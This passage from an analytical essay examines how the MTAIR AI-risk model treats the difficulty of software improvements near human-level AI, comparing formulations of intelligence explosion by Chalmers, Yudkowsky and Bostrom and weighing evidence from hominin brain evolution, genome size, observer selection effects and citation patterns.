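| Gains from adding hardware to HLMI | Smaller, so one project is less likely to pull far ahead |
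| Economic growth after HLMI | Slower |

The estimated hardware needs of emulation, neuromorphic AI and the cognitive-science approach do not depend on this node. Whether an intelligence explosion happens depends on a separate question, which is whether improvements beyond human level get harder at an exponential rate or faster.

Every change to the paths either delays HLMI or doesn't affect its date, but the effect on how suddenly it arrives is less clear. The model treats the remaining breakthroughs as similar in size, so the more there are, the less the last one adds. Emulation is an exception, because a project that is 99 percent finished would probably have far less than 99 percent of a brain's abilities. Hard improvements delay most other paths more than emulation, so they make it more likely that emulation comes first and causes a sudden jump. A later date also allows more time for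 hardware to accumulate, which was Shulman and Sandberg's reason for expecting a late transition to be sharp.

### Correlated errors

Because so many paths share the node, a mistake about it affects them all at once. Suppose four paths each have a 50 percent chance of succeeding by some date if improvements are easy and a 10 percent chance if they are hard, and easy and hard are equally likely. Each path then has a 30 percent chance overall. If the paths were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or 76 percent.

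With a shared node, the chance that at least one path succeeds is 94 percent if improvements are easy and 34 percent if they are hard, which averages 64 percent. Several paths therefore protect against failure less than they seem to. Being confident either way about how easy improvements are can shift the forecast by tens of percentage points.

Some correlation is realistic. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a thesis chapter on automating MTAIR's method, describes adding a shared influence as a natural way to represent outcomes that rise and fall together. For example, the culture of AI research might affect both the pace of progress and spending on safety.

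MTAIR's weakness is that its hybrid and cognitive-science paths have so few influences of their own. Small improvements might be easy for neural networks while nobody finds a good way to connect them to symbolic rules, but the model has no node for that problem. If the team misjudged how much brains can tell us about AI, nearly all the paths would be wrong in the same direction, so their agreement would not be evidence that the forecast was right.

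### The team's reasons and how far the numbers got

The team based its choice of node on debates about what happens once HLMI exists. It found that people's positions in those debates depended above all on how hard they thought it would be to make improvements at human level and beyond. For example, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano drew different lessons from human evolution, which the team interpreted as an underlying disagreement about this difficulty. The team called reducing so many arguments to a few such questions a simplifying assumption. It also described its treatment of hybrid software as very simple.

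In 2021 most of the numbers were planned but not yet collected. According to *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, the team had tested ways of eliciting expert opinion among themselves but not yet with outside experts. In one exercise, participants sorted cards with AI safety terms into groups and explained their choices. The aim was to find out whether experts meant the same thing by a term such as HLMI before asking them when it would arrive. The team acknowledged that the conceptual map might prove more valuable than the estimates.

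The 2022 report describes an initial software version that could take probabilities. Martin, Chrisman and Englander (2023), in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, then built a working numerical model with about 150 objects for a different purpose, which was to calculate the risk in an argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six steps leading to a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The model covers the software problem only in the first step, where users enter a single probability that a certain kind of advanced AI will be feasible by a date such as 2070. The expert answers included in the model span almost the whole range from 0 to 1 for that probability.

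The 2023 model also treats uncertainty about each of the six steps as independent. For two uncertain quantities x and y, the average of their product is

E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + cov(x, y)

where the covariance, cov(x, y), measures how far they tend to rise and fall together. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* acknowledges that the covariances are probably not zero, but the model sets them to zero. It therefore leaves out the kind of shared influence that connects the paths in the 2021 map.

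The team never quantified the full map, possibly in part because of the labour involved. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* estimates that formalising a single argument this way takes 200 to 400 expert hours, and that each update requires a near-complete rebuild. Those figures are rough, and the same chapter says MTAIR used structured expert interviews, which the team's own 2021 account does not mention.

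### The path AI has taken since 2021

AI development since 2021 has mostly followed MTAIR's deep learning path. Developers trained larger neural networks on text, and later on tasks with answers that a computer can check. *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that fairly straightforward methods, at a large enough scale, produced abstract reasoning more easily than most people would have predicted 10 or 15 years earlier. That counts against a strong version of the hard paths hypothesis, since ordinary text proved to be a broad training environment. But good environments still take considerable work, because developers have to design tasks for the later stages of training.

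The paths have also become harder to tell apart. Many language models can now run code or use a proof checker, and because both tools follow explicit symbolic rules, a forecaster could classify the combination as deep learning or as a hybrid. One of MTAIR's authors conceded in 2021 that the model did not handle approaches between its categories well. Brain emulation and neuromorphic AI have played little part in the leading systems. Events have therefore tested MTAIR's assumptions about deep learning much more than those about the cognitive-science approach, for which the model relies almost entirely on the difficulty node.

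## What "easy" and "hard" improvements can mean

MTAIR's difficulty node concerns small improvements near human level, but the team used it to judge how hard it would be to build all the software needed to get there. Improvements near human level can be easy even if reaching that level is hard. "Easy" and "hard" can describe how difficult the next improvement is, how that difficulty changes at higher levels, how much improvement is still needed, or the search for an idea nobody has had yet. MTAIR handles each of these in a different part of the model.

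| Question | Part of MTAIR's model |
|---|---|
| What does the next small improvement cost at human level? | The difficulty node |
| How does that cost change beyond human level? | A separate node for strongly increasing difficulty |
| How far is today's AI from human level? | An estimate of how many breakthroughs remain |
| Does a missing idea block the way? | In part, a node for "missing gears" |

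MTAIR uses "strongly increasing difficulty" to mean difficulty that rises exponentially or faster, which would make an intelligence explosion unlikely. The team used the missing-gears node and the number of remaining breakthroughs to judge how suddenly HLMI would arrive, not to estimate the software for the hybrid and cognitive-science paths.

### Adding up the steps

Suppose researchers could divide the route from today's AI to human level into n steps, each an equal gain in ability. If the steps cost c<sub>1</sub>, c<sub>2</sub> and so on, then

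software cost = c<sub>1</sub> + c<sub>2</sub> + … + c<sub>n</sub>

The difficulty node covers only the last few terms of this sum and the first few steps beyond human level. The table compares the effort that three imaginary routes would take, in thousands of researcher-years.

| Route | Cost of the last step | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps that cost 1 each | 1 | 10 |
| Ten steps, with the cost doubling from 1 each time | 512 | 1,023 |
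| Six steps that cost 1, 1, 1, 50, 1 and 1 | 1 | 55 |

On the doubling route, the last step accounts for half the total difficulty, so it is a good guide to the whole. On the six-step route, the last step is as easy as on the ten-step route with equally hard steps, but the total difficulty is more than five times as high because a single step well below human level accounts for 91 percent of it.

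If the last step before human-level AI is hard, the software will be hard to build, because the total effort can't be less than the effort for any one step. An easy last step isn't enough to conclude that the software will be easy to build. A forecaster also needs to know how many steps remain, and that no earlier step takes more effort than the last one. With n steps remaining, the total effort is then at most n times the effort for the last step.

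The condition on earlier steps would hold if researchers always made the easiest improvements first and gradually ran out of easy ones. But easy improvements often become available only after someone finds a new method, as happened with the Transformer.

The number of steps matters just as much. If every step takes the same effort, a route of ten thousand steps takes a thousand times as much effort as a route of ten. Hanson imagined twenty deep insights, each of which made an AI system twice as effective. Together they would improve it about a millionfold, which he thought was still nowhere near enough.

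The effort needed to build human-level AI software includes only the improvements up to human level. If each of those takes 1 unit of effort and the effort per improvement starts doubling only after that, the total is the same as if it had stayed at 1. A steep rise in difficulty beyond human level could therefore prevent an intelligence explosion without delaying HLMI.

### Missing ideas and missing gears

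A project can budget for a step that costs 50, but not for an essential idea that nobody has had.

One reader of MTAIR's work objected that the model blurred this difference by counting easy improvements in machine learning as evidence about HLMI. The reader suggested asking instead whether human-level AI depends on one big insight (or a handful, rather than 10,000), and whether anyone has had it yet. If someone has, today's systems should keep improving as developers scale them up. If nobody has, today's methods are a dead end, and improving them is like trying to reach the moon by climbing bigger trees. Progress would then look hard until the discovery and easy after it. The reader leaned towards the view that the insight was still missing, but thought either answer made a fast transition more likely.

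The team mostly agreed, but replied that a single big breakthrough is only one way improvements could turn out to be easy at human level. Another is a "missing gear", a piece that makes the rest of the system work once it is in place. It might be as minor as a changed training setting. They left the details to later posts in the series. The reader also asked them to specify whether "machine learning" meant today's algorithms, those in a future HLMI, or all of them.

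This reply explains why the node has a broad name, but it doesn't justify the shortcut for software. If one insight is missing, improvements at human level may well be easy, and MTAIR's estimate of the chance that hybrid software succeeds would then rise, even though the missing insight is a reason to lower it.

The objection also makes current progress harder to interpret. On the six-step route above, the first three steps are easy and the fourth is hard. Researchers' progress at either stage is not a reliable guide to how hard improvements will be at human level.

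The term "missing gear" refers to how much ability the last piece adds, however much work it takes to find. That piece could be a training setting that someone discovers in an afternoon, or the last part of a brain emulation, which could take decades.

For paths without a missing gear, the team planned to estimate how many breakthroughs remain. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* suggested that AI had gone through three major paradigms (hand-coded knowledge, deep search and deep learning) and perhaps ten times as many decent-sized breakthroughs. An "intermediate" distance meant three to nine more paradigms and 10 to 100 more breakthroughs. "Few" meant anything below that range, including no breakthroughs, and "a huge number" meant anything above it.

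The AI researcher Stuart Russell listed four breakthroughs still to come: language or common-sense understanding, cumulative learning, discovering hierarchy, and managing mental activity. The team thought that each of these might be a series of breakthroughs as they used the term, though they had not settled on a definition of a fundamental breakthrough. The same amount of work could therefore be counted as four breakthroughs or as forty.

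MTAIR's count of remaining breakthroughs can't supply the missing estimate of distance either, because the count is inferred partly from the difficulty node and partly from the date of HLMI. A late date suggests that many breakthroughs remain. This inference is reasonable for judging how sudden HLMI's arrival will be, but using the same count to work out the date would be circular. The model also omits the resources each breakthrough would require.

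### How the choice of scale changes the answer

These sums assume steps of equal size, but there is no agreed way to tell whether two steps in intelligence are equal. Suppose a program solves one problem an hour, and each year of research lets it solve one more an hour. If a step is one extra problem an hour, every step takes a year. If a step is instead a doubling, going from one problem to two takes a year, from two to four takes two years, and from four to eight takes four. By that measure, improvements become exponentially harder, which is MTAIR's definition of strongly increasing difficulty, even though the research is the same.

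Conversely, if the program's output doubles every year, each doubling takes the same amount of time, but each increase of one problem per hour takes less time than the one before.

Chalmers recognised this problem in his argument for an intelligence explosion. He wrote that if the argument works for one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails for some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore limited the argument to measures that fit people's intuitions about intelligence. Intuition may be enough to judge whether a machine far surpasses people. It is less useful for estimating how hard software will be to build, because it gives little idea whether the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee is larger than that between a chimpanzee and a person.

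Even in chess, which has a precise rating scale, how hard improvement looks depends on the measure. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, notes that exponential growth in a chess program's computing power produces roughly linear gains in Elo rating. Suppose that each doubling of computing power adds 60 points. The computing power needed then grows exponentially with the rating. But under the Elo formula, 60 points also multiply the odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 1.4 (counting a draw as half a win), so quadrupling the computing power doubles the odds. This means the computing power needed grows only with the square of the odds.

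Test scores with a maximum are especially misleading because they leave less room for gains as they rise. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 points in 2025, while yearly research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. The paper concludes that returns are diminishing, but the smaller gain could represent just as much progress. A gain of 16.1 points from a score of 60 removes about 40 percent of the wrong answers, and so does a gain of 3.6 points from 91. The figures are therefore poor evidence that AI has become harder to improve.

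The MTAIR team called the intelligence axis on its graphs "inherently fuzzy" and suggested that a logarithmic scale might suit it better. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, asked what it would mean for one computer to be twice as smart as another. It might compute twice as many square roots in the same time, or forecast the weather a fixed number of days further ahead. Doubling the computing power could double the number of square roots but add only a constant number of days to the forecast.

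Anyone asking whether improvements are easy has to choose a unit of improvement and keep to it. The unit might be one more task from a fixed list or a halving of errors on a particular test. Researchers who study software progress often use doublings of efficiency. The measured returns to research effort, r, depend on the unit chosen.

### Three formulations of the difficulty

Chalmers, Yudkowsky and Bostrom each proposed a way to state how hard it is to improve a mind. All three were mainly interested in what happens after AI reaches human level.

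Chalmers's proportionality thesis is that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems." Suppose people build a system 10 percent more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis holds, that system can build another 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and after 49 generations intelligence has grown more than a hundredfold. If the gains instead fall from 10 percent to 5 percent, then to 2.5 percent and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21 percent above its starting point.

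The thesis is about how difficulty changes beyond human level. It leaves open how much work each step takes, so a generation could take a week or a century. It applies only once people have built a system more intelligent than themselves, so it doesn't cover how hard that first system is to build. Chalmers defended that earlier step with separate arguments, including one from brain emulation.

Yudkowsky asked about returns on cognitive reinvestment. A system invests computing power, speed or better algorithms in mental work that produces larger, faster or better-designed minds, and the return is how much further improvement this yields. He illustrated it with a nuclear reactor, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. Engineers use k for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces.

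Applied to AI, k would be the amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement makes possible. If k stays below 1, one initial unit leads to a total of

1 + k + k<sup>2</sup> + … = 1 / (1 − k)

The total is two units if k is 0.5 and ten if k is 0.9, and it has no limit if k is 1 or more. Yudkowsky called the possible outcomes an intelligence fizzle (k below 1), an intelligence combustion (k slightly above 1) and an intelligence explosion (k well above 1).

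The argument for a fizzle is that returns on mental work may follow a logarithmic law like Vinge's. If the gain equals the natural logarithm of the work, 1,000 units of mental work yield a gain of 6.908. Adding that gain to the original 1,000 units raises the next gain only to 6.915, so reinvestment achieves almost nothing. Yudkowsky doubted that any one law covered all such investments. He listed cases as different as chess programs, microchips and human evolution, and concluded that returns depend on the kind of investment.

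Like Chalmers's thesis, k mainly concerns how difficulty changes once AI can improve itself. It does not determine how fast the change happens. In the first man-made chain reaction, in 1942, k was 1.0006. The number of neutrons doubled only every two minutes because a small share of them emerged after a delay. With the same k and no delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. *Why AI may not foom* ("foom" is slang for a sudden intelligence explosion) objects that the reactor comparison therefore gives no time scale for AI.

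*Why AI may not foom* instead makes the role of research effort clearer by sorting possible improvements into groups that each double the software's quality, then comparing the effort each group takes with the effort the previous one took. If an AI does all its own research and doubling its quality doubles its research output, progress is steady when each group takes twice as much effort as the last. Progress slows if the effort more than doubles and speeds up if it less than doubles.

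On the route with ten steps, the first step takes one unit of work and each later step takes twice as much work as the one before. A human workforce that completes one unit a year would take 1,023 years to finish. An AI that starts at the same pace but doubles its output with every step would take ten years.

The same arithmetic shows a flaw in MTAIR's definition of strongly increasing difficulty. Suppose each doubling of software quality takes 50 percent more work than the last, and waiting for experiments never limits progress. The work required then rises exponentially, which in MTAIR's model should prevent an explosion driven by software. But the AI works twice as fast after each doubling, so each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, infinitely many would take only four years in total. The definition needs to specify how fast the exponential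 rise is and what size of improvement it applies to.

*Why AI may not foom* also reverses MTAIR's shortcut, using the effort needed to reach human level to estimate the effort needed for the next improvement. It supposes that the world's AI researchers need 80 years to build an AI that matches their combined research ability. In its first year, that AI would add one more year's worth of progress, or about 1.3 percent. At that rate, it would need more than 50 years to double the quality of its software. The estimate assumes that the next year of research is as productive as the average of the previous 80, and MTAIR's shortcut requires some form of the same assumption.

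Testing these ideas on real systems takes care. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that a system can change how it tries to improve without getting better at improving. A gain may also come from extra computing power. The survey recommends running both the old and revised procedures and comparing the improvements each goes on to produce. One system it covers, MASS, reuses its updated model to search for and judge further improvements, but over only two cycles, which is too few to show whether gains are growing or shrinking.

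Bostrom's version is an equation. As *Superintelligence 6* summarises it:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people or machines apply to making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists that effort. If recalcitrance doubles, the same effort produces improvement at half the rate.

Recalcitrance at human level is the cost of the next improvement there, so it corresponds to MTAIR's difficulty node. The way it changes at higher levels corresponds to strongly increasing difficulty. Bostrom's equation can also represent the whole software cost, because total effort is recalcitrance added up over every level on the way:

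total effort = ∫ R(I) dI, from today's intelligence to human level

Here R(I) is the recalcitrance at intelligence I, and the equation is the continuous form of the sum of steps. But Bostrom used it for the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) says that such work often begins with a system that already has human-level abilities in some areas. So although the equation can include the remaining distance to human-level AI, Bostrom's analysis gives no values for it.

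Bostrom thought the recalcitrance of AI algorithms could be very low if researchers found one last key insight when much else was ready. *Superintelligence 6* replied that this was conceivable but seemed rare on a large scale, and that the same argument would apply to any project. Recalcitrance could also be low at that moment even if the search for the insight had been long and costly.

Bostrom also expected easy gains from buying more hardware and from letting a human-level AI read the internet. The guide suggested that developers would probably have made these gains already on the way to human level. This was right, since developers now train systems on vast amounts of hardware and internet text well before they reach human level. An improvement that would be easy for a new AI built in isolation may therefore no longer be available to a real one.

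### If intelligence has no single scale

The AI researcher François Chollet rejects the assumption that general intelligence is one quantity that can rise or fall. He argues that intelligence "can only be understood with respect to a specific problem" and that human intelligence is highly specialised. For example, the brain has built-in expectations about having hands that grab and eyes that move. On this view, there is no definite answer to how hard it is to improve general intelligence by a small amount.

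*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* describes a hypothetical system with separate scores from 0 to 100 for social, spatial and scientific intelligence, such as 0, 42 and 98. Each combination of scores differs in how difficult it is to build and how powerful it is. A small social improvement might then be easy while a small scientific one was very hard, so no single number could describe the next step. The post maintains that general intelligence is possible, but suggests it may be much harder to build than people imagine.

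If a mind consists of many specialised parts, improving any one of them may also do little for the whole mind. *Why AI may not foom* gives the example of a programmer who spends 5 percent of the working day looking through code. A tool that made this instantaneous would speed up the programmer's work by only about 5 percent.

MTAIR treats Chollet's view as a reason to believe in a practical upper limit to intelligence not far above human level. This fits his view poorly, because a machine could outperform people at every task on a list even if no single scale ranked machine and human intelligence.

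Chalmers offered a reply that needs no general measure of intelligence. It starts from one ability, such as programming, that helps a system build successors with more of it. If people can build a system that programs better than they do, and each gain in programming ability brings a proportionate gain in the ability to build better programming systems, then programming ability will grow rapidly. Other abilities, such as scientific reasoning, will grow with it if they are closely enough connected to programming.

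This answers Chollet's objection to a single scale, but the answer depends on how closely different abilities are connected, which Chalmers accepted was an open question. The same question affects the software cost, because the definition of HLMI covers a wide range of economic tasks. If those tasks have little in common, the cost will be close to the sum of many separate projects, and easy improvements in a machine's programming ability will not make it better at a travel agent's work. If one method can learn most of the tasks, nearly all the cost may lie in finding and scaling up that method.

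## Evidence from evolution, brains and the history of AI

The MTAIR team had no human-level AI to study, so they drew analogies from five areas where intelligence had developed or improved: human evolution, the brain, human culture, machine learning and the longer history of AI. The model in *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* starts with these analogies and general beliefs about intelligence. The analogies supply about a dozen findings, which set the probabilities for the difficulty node and for strongly increasing difficulty.

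### Turning findings into a probability

MTAIR combines the findings with a naive Bayes classifier. For each finding, someone estimates how likely it would be if improvements near human level were easy, and how likely it would be if they were hard. Dividing the first number by the second gives a likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 favours "easy" and a ratio below 1 favours "hard". The classifier multiplies the ratios together:

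odds of easy = prior odds × ratio for each finding

To take an example with invented numbers, suppose the odds that improvements are easy start out even. A small human genome is twice as likely if improvements are easy as if they are hard, so its ratio is 2. A uniform cortex has a ratio of 1.5, and an ordinary pattern of citations in machine learning has a ratio of 0.7. The odds become 1 × 2 × 1.5 × 0.7, or 2.1 to 1, which is a 68 percent chance that improvements are easy.

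The team chose this method because it separates the truth of a finding from its relevance to AI. An expert on fossils can judge whether brain growth accelerated without having a view on AI. Suppose the acceleration had a 60 percent chance of happening if improvements are easy and a 30 percent chance if they are hard. Starting from even odds, the chance that improvements are easy is 67 percent if the acceleration happened and 36 percent if it didn't. A forecaster who is 80 percent sure that it happened can average these two figures, giving the first a weight of 80 percent, and get 61 percent.

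The method is "naive" because it assumes that the findings are independent of one another once we know whether improvements are easy. The findings about the genome and the cortex probably violate this assumption. If the brain uses a simple learning method, that would explain both why the genome is small and why the cortex looks uniform. If the cortex's uniformity adds no evidence beyond the genome's size, its ratio should be 1 instead of 1.5, and the odds fall to 1.4 to 1, or 58 percent.

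The error can grow much larger with more findings. Twelve findings with a ratio of 1.3 each give odds of 23 to 1, or 96 percent. If they amount to only four independent pieces of evidence, the odds are 2.9 to 1, or 74 percent. One remedy is to group the findings that share an explanation and estimate a single ratio for the group. The small genome, the uniform cortex, the success of large neural networks and the bitter lesson could all belong to one group, since a simple, general learning method would make each of them more likely.

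### The growth of hominin brains

Hominins are humans and the extinct species more closely related to us than to chimpanzees. According to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, the earliest hominins had brains of about 350 millilitres. About seven million years later, in the late Palaeolithic, the average for *Homo sapiens* was 1,499 millilitres.

Yudkowsky took this growth as evidence that extra brain tissue was becoming more useful, presumably because its wiring had improved. Natural selection should favour a larger brain only when the benefit outweighs the extra energy it needs. If improvements had become much harder as hominins approached human intelligence, he would have expected growth to slow.

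That inference depends on how strongly evolution was selecting for intelligence. Christiano argued that this selection had been weak until recently. If, for example, selection became ten times stronger and intelligence rose only five times faster, each unit of selection would have achieved half as much as before, which would mean that improvements were getting harder.

The fossils support the claim that brain growth accelerated. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* compared four statistical models of brain size relative to body size, and the two that included acceleration fitted best. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) analysed 285 measurements of skull capacity. They repeated the analysis with 1,000 versions of the data and the family tree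 to allow for uncertain dates, body weights and relationships. They found that brain size increased within species, and increased faster in later ones. They thought this was because selection was stronger at some times than at others, the possibility Christiano raised.

Researchers also dispute whether selection drove the growth at all. *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo* (Hubbe and Harvati, 2026) tested six evolutionary processes against 63 fossil skulls and 24 recent ones. For the main change in braincase shape leading to *Homo sapiens*, random change without a direction received 96 percent of the statistical support, while steady selection in one direction received less than 4 percent.

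This doesn't rule out selection. The method favours simpler explanations when several fit about equally well, and Hubbe and Harvati acknowledge that they may have had too few groups of fossils to detect short bursts of selection. In *Accelerated evolution increased craniofacial divergence between humans and great apes*, Gómez-Robles, Drennan and colleagues (2025) compared the skulls of living humans and apes and found about twice as much change on the human branch as they would expect if all the species had evolved at the same rate. They took this as a sign of strong selection. The two results may be compatible, because Gómez-Robles and colleagues averaged over the whole period since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, while Hubbe and Harvati looked only at changes within the genus *Homo*.

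Selection could also have enlarged the brain indirectly. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) presents a mathematical model that reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species. In the model, brains grow without direct selection for their size, because brain size is genetically correlated with the number of late-developing ovarian follicles. This happens when individuals face a difficult environment and have something like cumulative culture.

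If intelligence rose this much with little direct selection for it, improving it might have been very easy. But these studies all concern the size or shape of brains and skulls, and intelligence may not increase in proportion to brain size. Hubbe and Harvati suggest that meat and cooking may have relaxed the limits on how much energy a brain could use. If so, hominin brain growth is most like adding hardware to an existing AI design. It would be some evidence that the primate brain works well at larger sizes, but not evidence of how hard that design was to find. Without a measure of past selection pressure, the speed of brain growth should be given a likelihood ratio close to 1.

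### Why observers always find that intelligence evolved

Moravec and Chalmers argued that because evolution, a blind process, produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it too, probably before long. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that this argument doesn't account for an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because some facts must be true for anyone to exist to observe them.

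Even if human-level intelligence evolved on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life, anyone wondering how hard it was to evolve would live on a planet where it had. We would therefore observe that it evolved on our planet whether it evolves on almost all planets with life or almost none.

How much this weakens the argument depends on how to reason from the fact that you exist, which philosophers have not settled. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the question with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms and have to guess how the coin landed.

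Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if someone had picked you at random from all the people who exist. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only one person in a hundred is. The odds are therefore 100 to 1 in favour of heads. Under the self-indication assumption, you also favour possibilities in which more people exist. Tails produces a hundred times as many people, which exactly cancels the evidence from your room number, so the odds are even.

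The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because more planets would then have observers like us. This effect could outweigh evidence that made the opposite view a trillion trillion times as probable. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to reaching such a firm conclusion almost without looking at the facts. If we use only the self-sampling assumption, we can't infer how hard it was for human intelligence to evolve from the mere fact that it evolved on Earth, so we need evidence of a kind that observers would not be bound to find.

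Other intelligent animals provide some evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses went on to evolve large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows and elephants also evolved intelligence separately. People could have existed even if every octopus and crow had been stupid, so the selection effect doesn't explain these cases. They suggest that getting from a simple nervous system to a clever animal is not extraordinarily hard.

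They leave two other stages in the evolution of intelligence uncertain. The common ancestor already had nerve cells, which may have taken great luck to evolve, and no other living animal has reached human-level intelligence. The separate branches may not be fully independent either. One reader of the paper pointed to data in which land animals' brains stopped growing relative to their bodies in the age of the dinosaurs, and started again only after the mass extinction that ended it. Crows, elephants and humans may therefore all owe their intelligence to that extinction, which was an accident.

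The timing of evolution provides further evidence. In this argument, a hard step is one that would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. Hanson compared evolutionary steps to locks. In his analogy, people each have one hour to pick five locks, which would take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, and we hear only from those who succeed. In a typical success, the three hardest locks each take roughly a quarter to a third of an hour, even though the hardest normally takes 100 times as long as the easiest of the three. We therefore can't tell from the fossil record how hard each hard step was.

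It can limit how many there were. If a planet completes n hard steps within its habitable period, the chance that it does so within the first fraction f of that period is

f<sup>n</sup>

Humans appeared when about 80 percent of Earth's habitable period had passed. The chance of finishing that early is 0.8<sup>7</sup>, or 21 percent, if there were seven hard steps, and about one in five billion if there were a hundred. The same model implies that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

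This is reasonably good evidence that the route from an ape's intelligence to a person's did not need a long series of lucky accidents. It is weaker evidence about engineering, because a change that takes evolution half a million years isn't a hard step in this model but might still be very difficult for engineers to reproduce. Shulman and Bostrom say that inferring how hard a problem is for engineers from how hard it was for evolution needs separate support, such as evidence that people are getting better at solving problems of this kind.

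### Genome size and the design of the brain

The human genome contains about 750 megabytes of information, less than many computer programs. Yudkowsky argued that the brain's design must therefore be fairly simple. Only part of the genome concerns the brain, so the instructions for learning should be smaller still. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) expects an algorithm much smaller than 100 megabytes to be enough, given as much data as a person receives.

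A short program can still be very hard to find. A 100-megabyte file has 800 million bits, so there are 2<sup>800,000,000</sup> possible files of that size, and almost all of them are useless. Erdil estimates that a human brain performs about 10<sup>24</sup> operations by the age of 30. The only limit he gives for the evolutionary search that produced the brain's learning algorithm is that it took much less than 10<sup>45</sup> operations, a figure based on the physics of computation. The search could therefore have taken many orders of magnitude more operations than the learning. The genome limits the program's length, but how hard the software is to build depends mostly on the search.

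Another problem, raised by a reader of the MTAIR team's work, is that genes can be short because the environment supplies much of the information that shapes an adult brain. This problem matters less if developers can supply the same information as training data.

The structure of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is more direct evidence. If the same circuit handles vision, hearing and planning, then one learning method may be enough for all of them. When researchers rerouted signals from ferrets' eyes to a part of the brain that normally handles hearing, that part began to process visual information. Some blind people learn to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, apparently using regions that sighted people use for seeing. However, regions with particular functions are in much the same places in everyone's brain, which suggests that evolution has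 specialised them to some degree.

If the number of neurons predicted intelligence well, that would also suggest a common method that improves with size. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a chimpanzee brain about 28 billion. But an African elephant brain has about 250 billion, and few people think elephants are more intelligent than humans. The MTAIR team's claim avoids this problem because it is only about neurons in the cortex. Even so, species also differ in their bodies, senses and ways of life, so comparing their neuron counts doesn't isolate the effect of size.

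Even if the cortex uses one simple method, that doesn't show whether AI researchers have already found an equally good one.

### Differences in ability among people

John von Neumann had the same basic brain design as everyone else but was far better than average at mathematics and science. The MTAIR team took such differences as evidence that small changes can bring large gains at human level. They also noted that moods, stimulants and psychedelics sometimes improve people's thinking, and that a few people reportedly gain abilities after brain damage. If the human brain were already the best possible version of its design, crude changes like these should almost always make it worse.

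However, evolution selected for reproduction, and intelligence has drawbacks, such as the higher energy use and slower maturation that Shulman and Bostrom mention. Natural selection may have eliminated traits that sharpened attention, as some drugs do, because they also disturbed sleep or appetite. AI developers can ignore many of these drawbacks, so the objection does little to weaken the argument.

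A stronger objection is that exceptional people may have fewer small faults in a shared design. Removing faults would then produce large differences within the human range but little improvement beyond it. In that case, the finding would still be evidence that improvements are easy at human level, but it would count for much less in estimating whether difficulty increases strongly.

This is probably the best biological evidence about the difficulty node itself, because it concerns small changes at exactly the right level. It is poor evidence about the total work needed to build the software, because everyone in the comparison already has a complete human brain, and the differences among them don't show how much work it takes to design one.

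### Citations and the size of breakthroughs

Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go without human knowledge of the game, as evidence that AI can advance in large jumps. Hanson replied that one large advance should change our expectations no more than one large earthquake changes our estimate of how often earthquakes happen. He proposed a test using the research literature. If AI progress came in unusually large pieces, a few papers should receive an unusually large share of the citations.

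In most disciplines, the distribution of citations has nearly the same shape once you divide each paper's count by the average for its field and year. Hanson expected recent machine learning to fit the pattern. If it does, progress would depend on many small contributions, which the MTAIR team took as a possible reason to think improvements are hard.

Hanson himself raised the objection that citations might reflect a paper's rank within its field instead of the size of its contribution. Suppose the best advance is ten times as valuable as the typical one in one field, and a thousand times as valuable in another. If researchers in both fields give the same share of citations to papers of the same rank, the two citation curves will be identical. Hanson thought this unlikely, but the similarity of citation curves across so many disciplines makes the objection worth taking seriously.

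Steady contributions can precede a sudden jump in ability. A commenter gave the first atomic bomb as an example. Many of the improvements that led to it did not increase the size of the largest explosion anyone could produce, until together they produced one equal to 22,000 tons of TNT.

The inference from small contributions to hard improvements is also weak, because each small advance can be easy even if many are needed. Citation patterns are better evidence about how many advances are needed than about how hard each one is. They should have only a modest effect on the difficulty node, although they count against the idea that one insight will produce human-level AI.

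### The scientific method and better organisation

People became far better at understanding and controlling nature after they adopted the scientific method, even though their brains hardly changed. Yudkowsky argued that AI might make similar leaps from simple changes in how it works. He also pointed out that human researchers have to communicate through language, which is slow and imprecise. Wei Dai, another writer on AI, argued that organisations of AI systems could grow larger than human ones before coordination problems outweighed the benefits of size.

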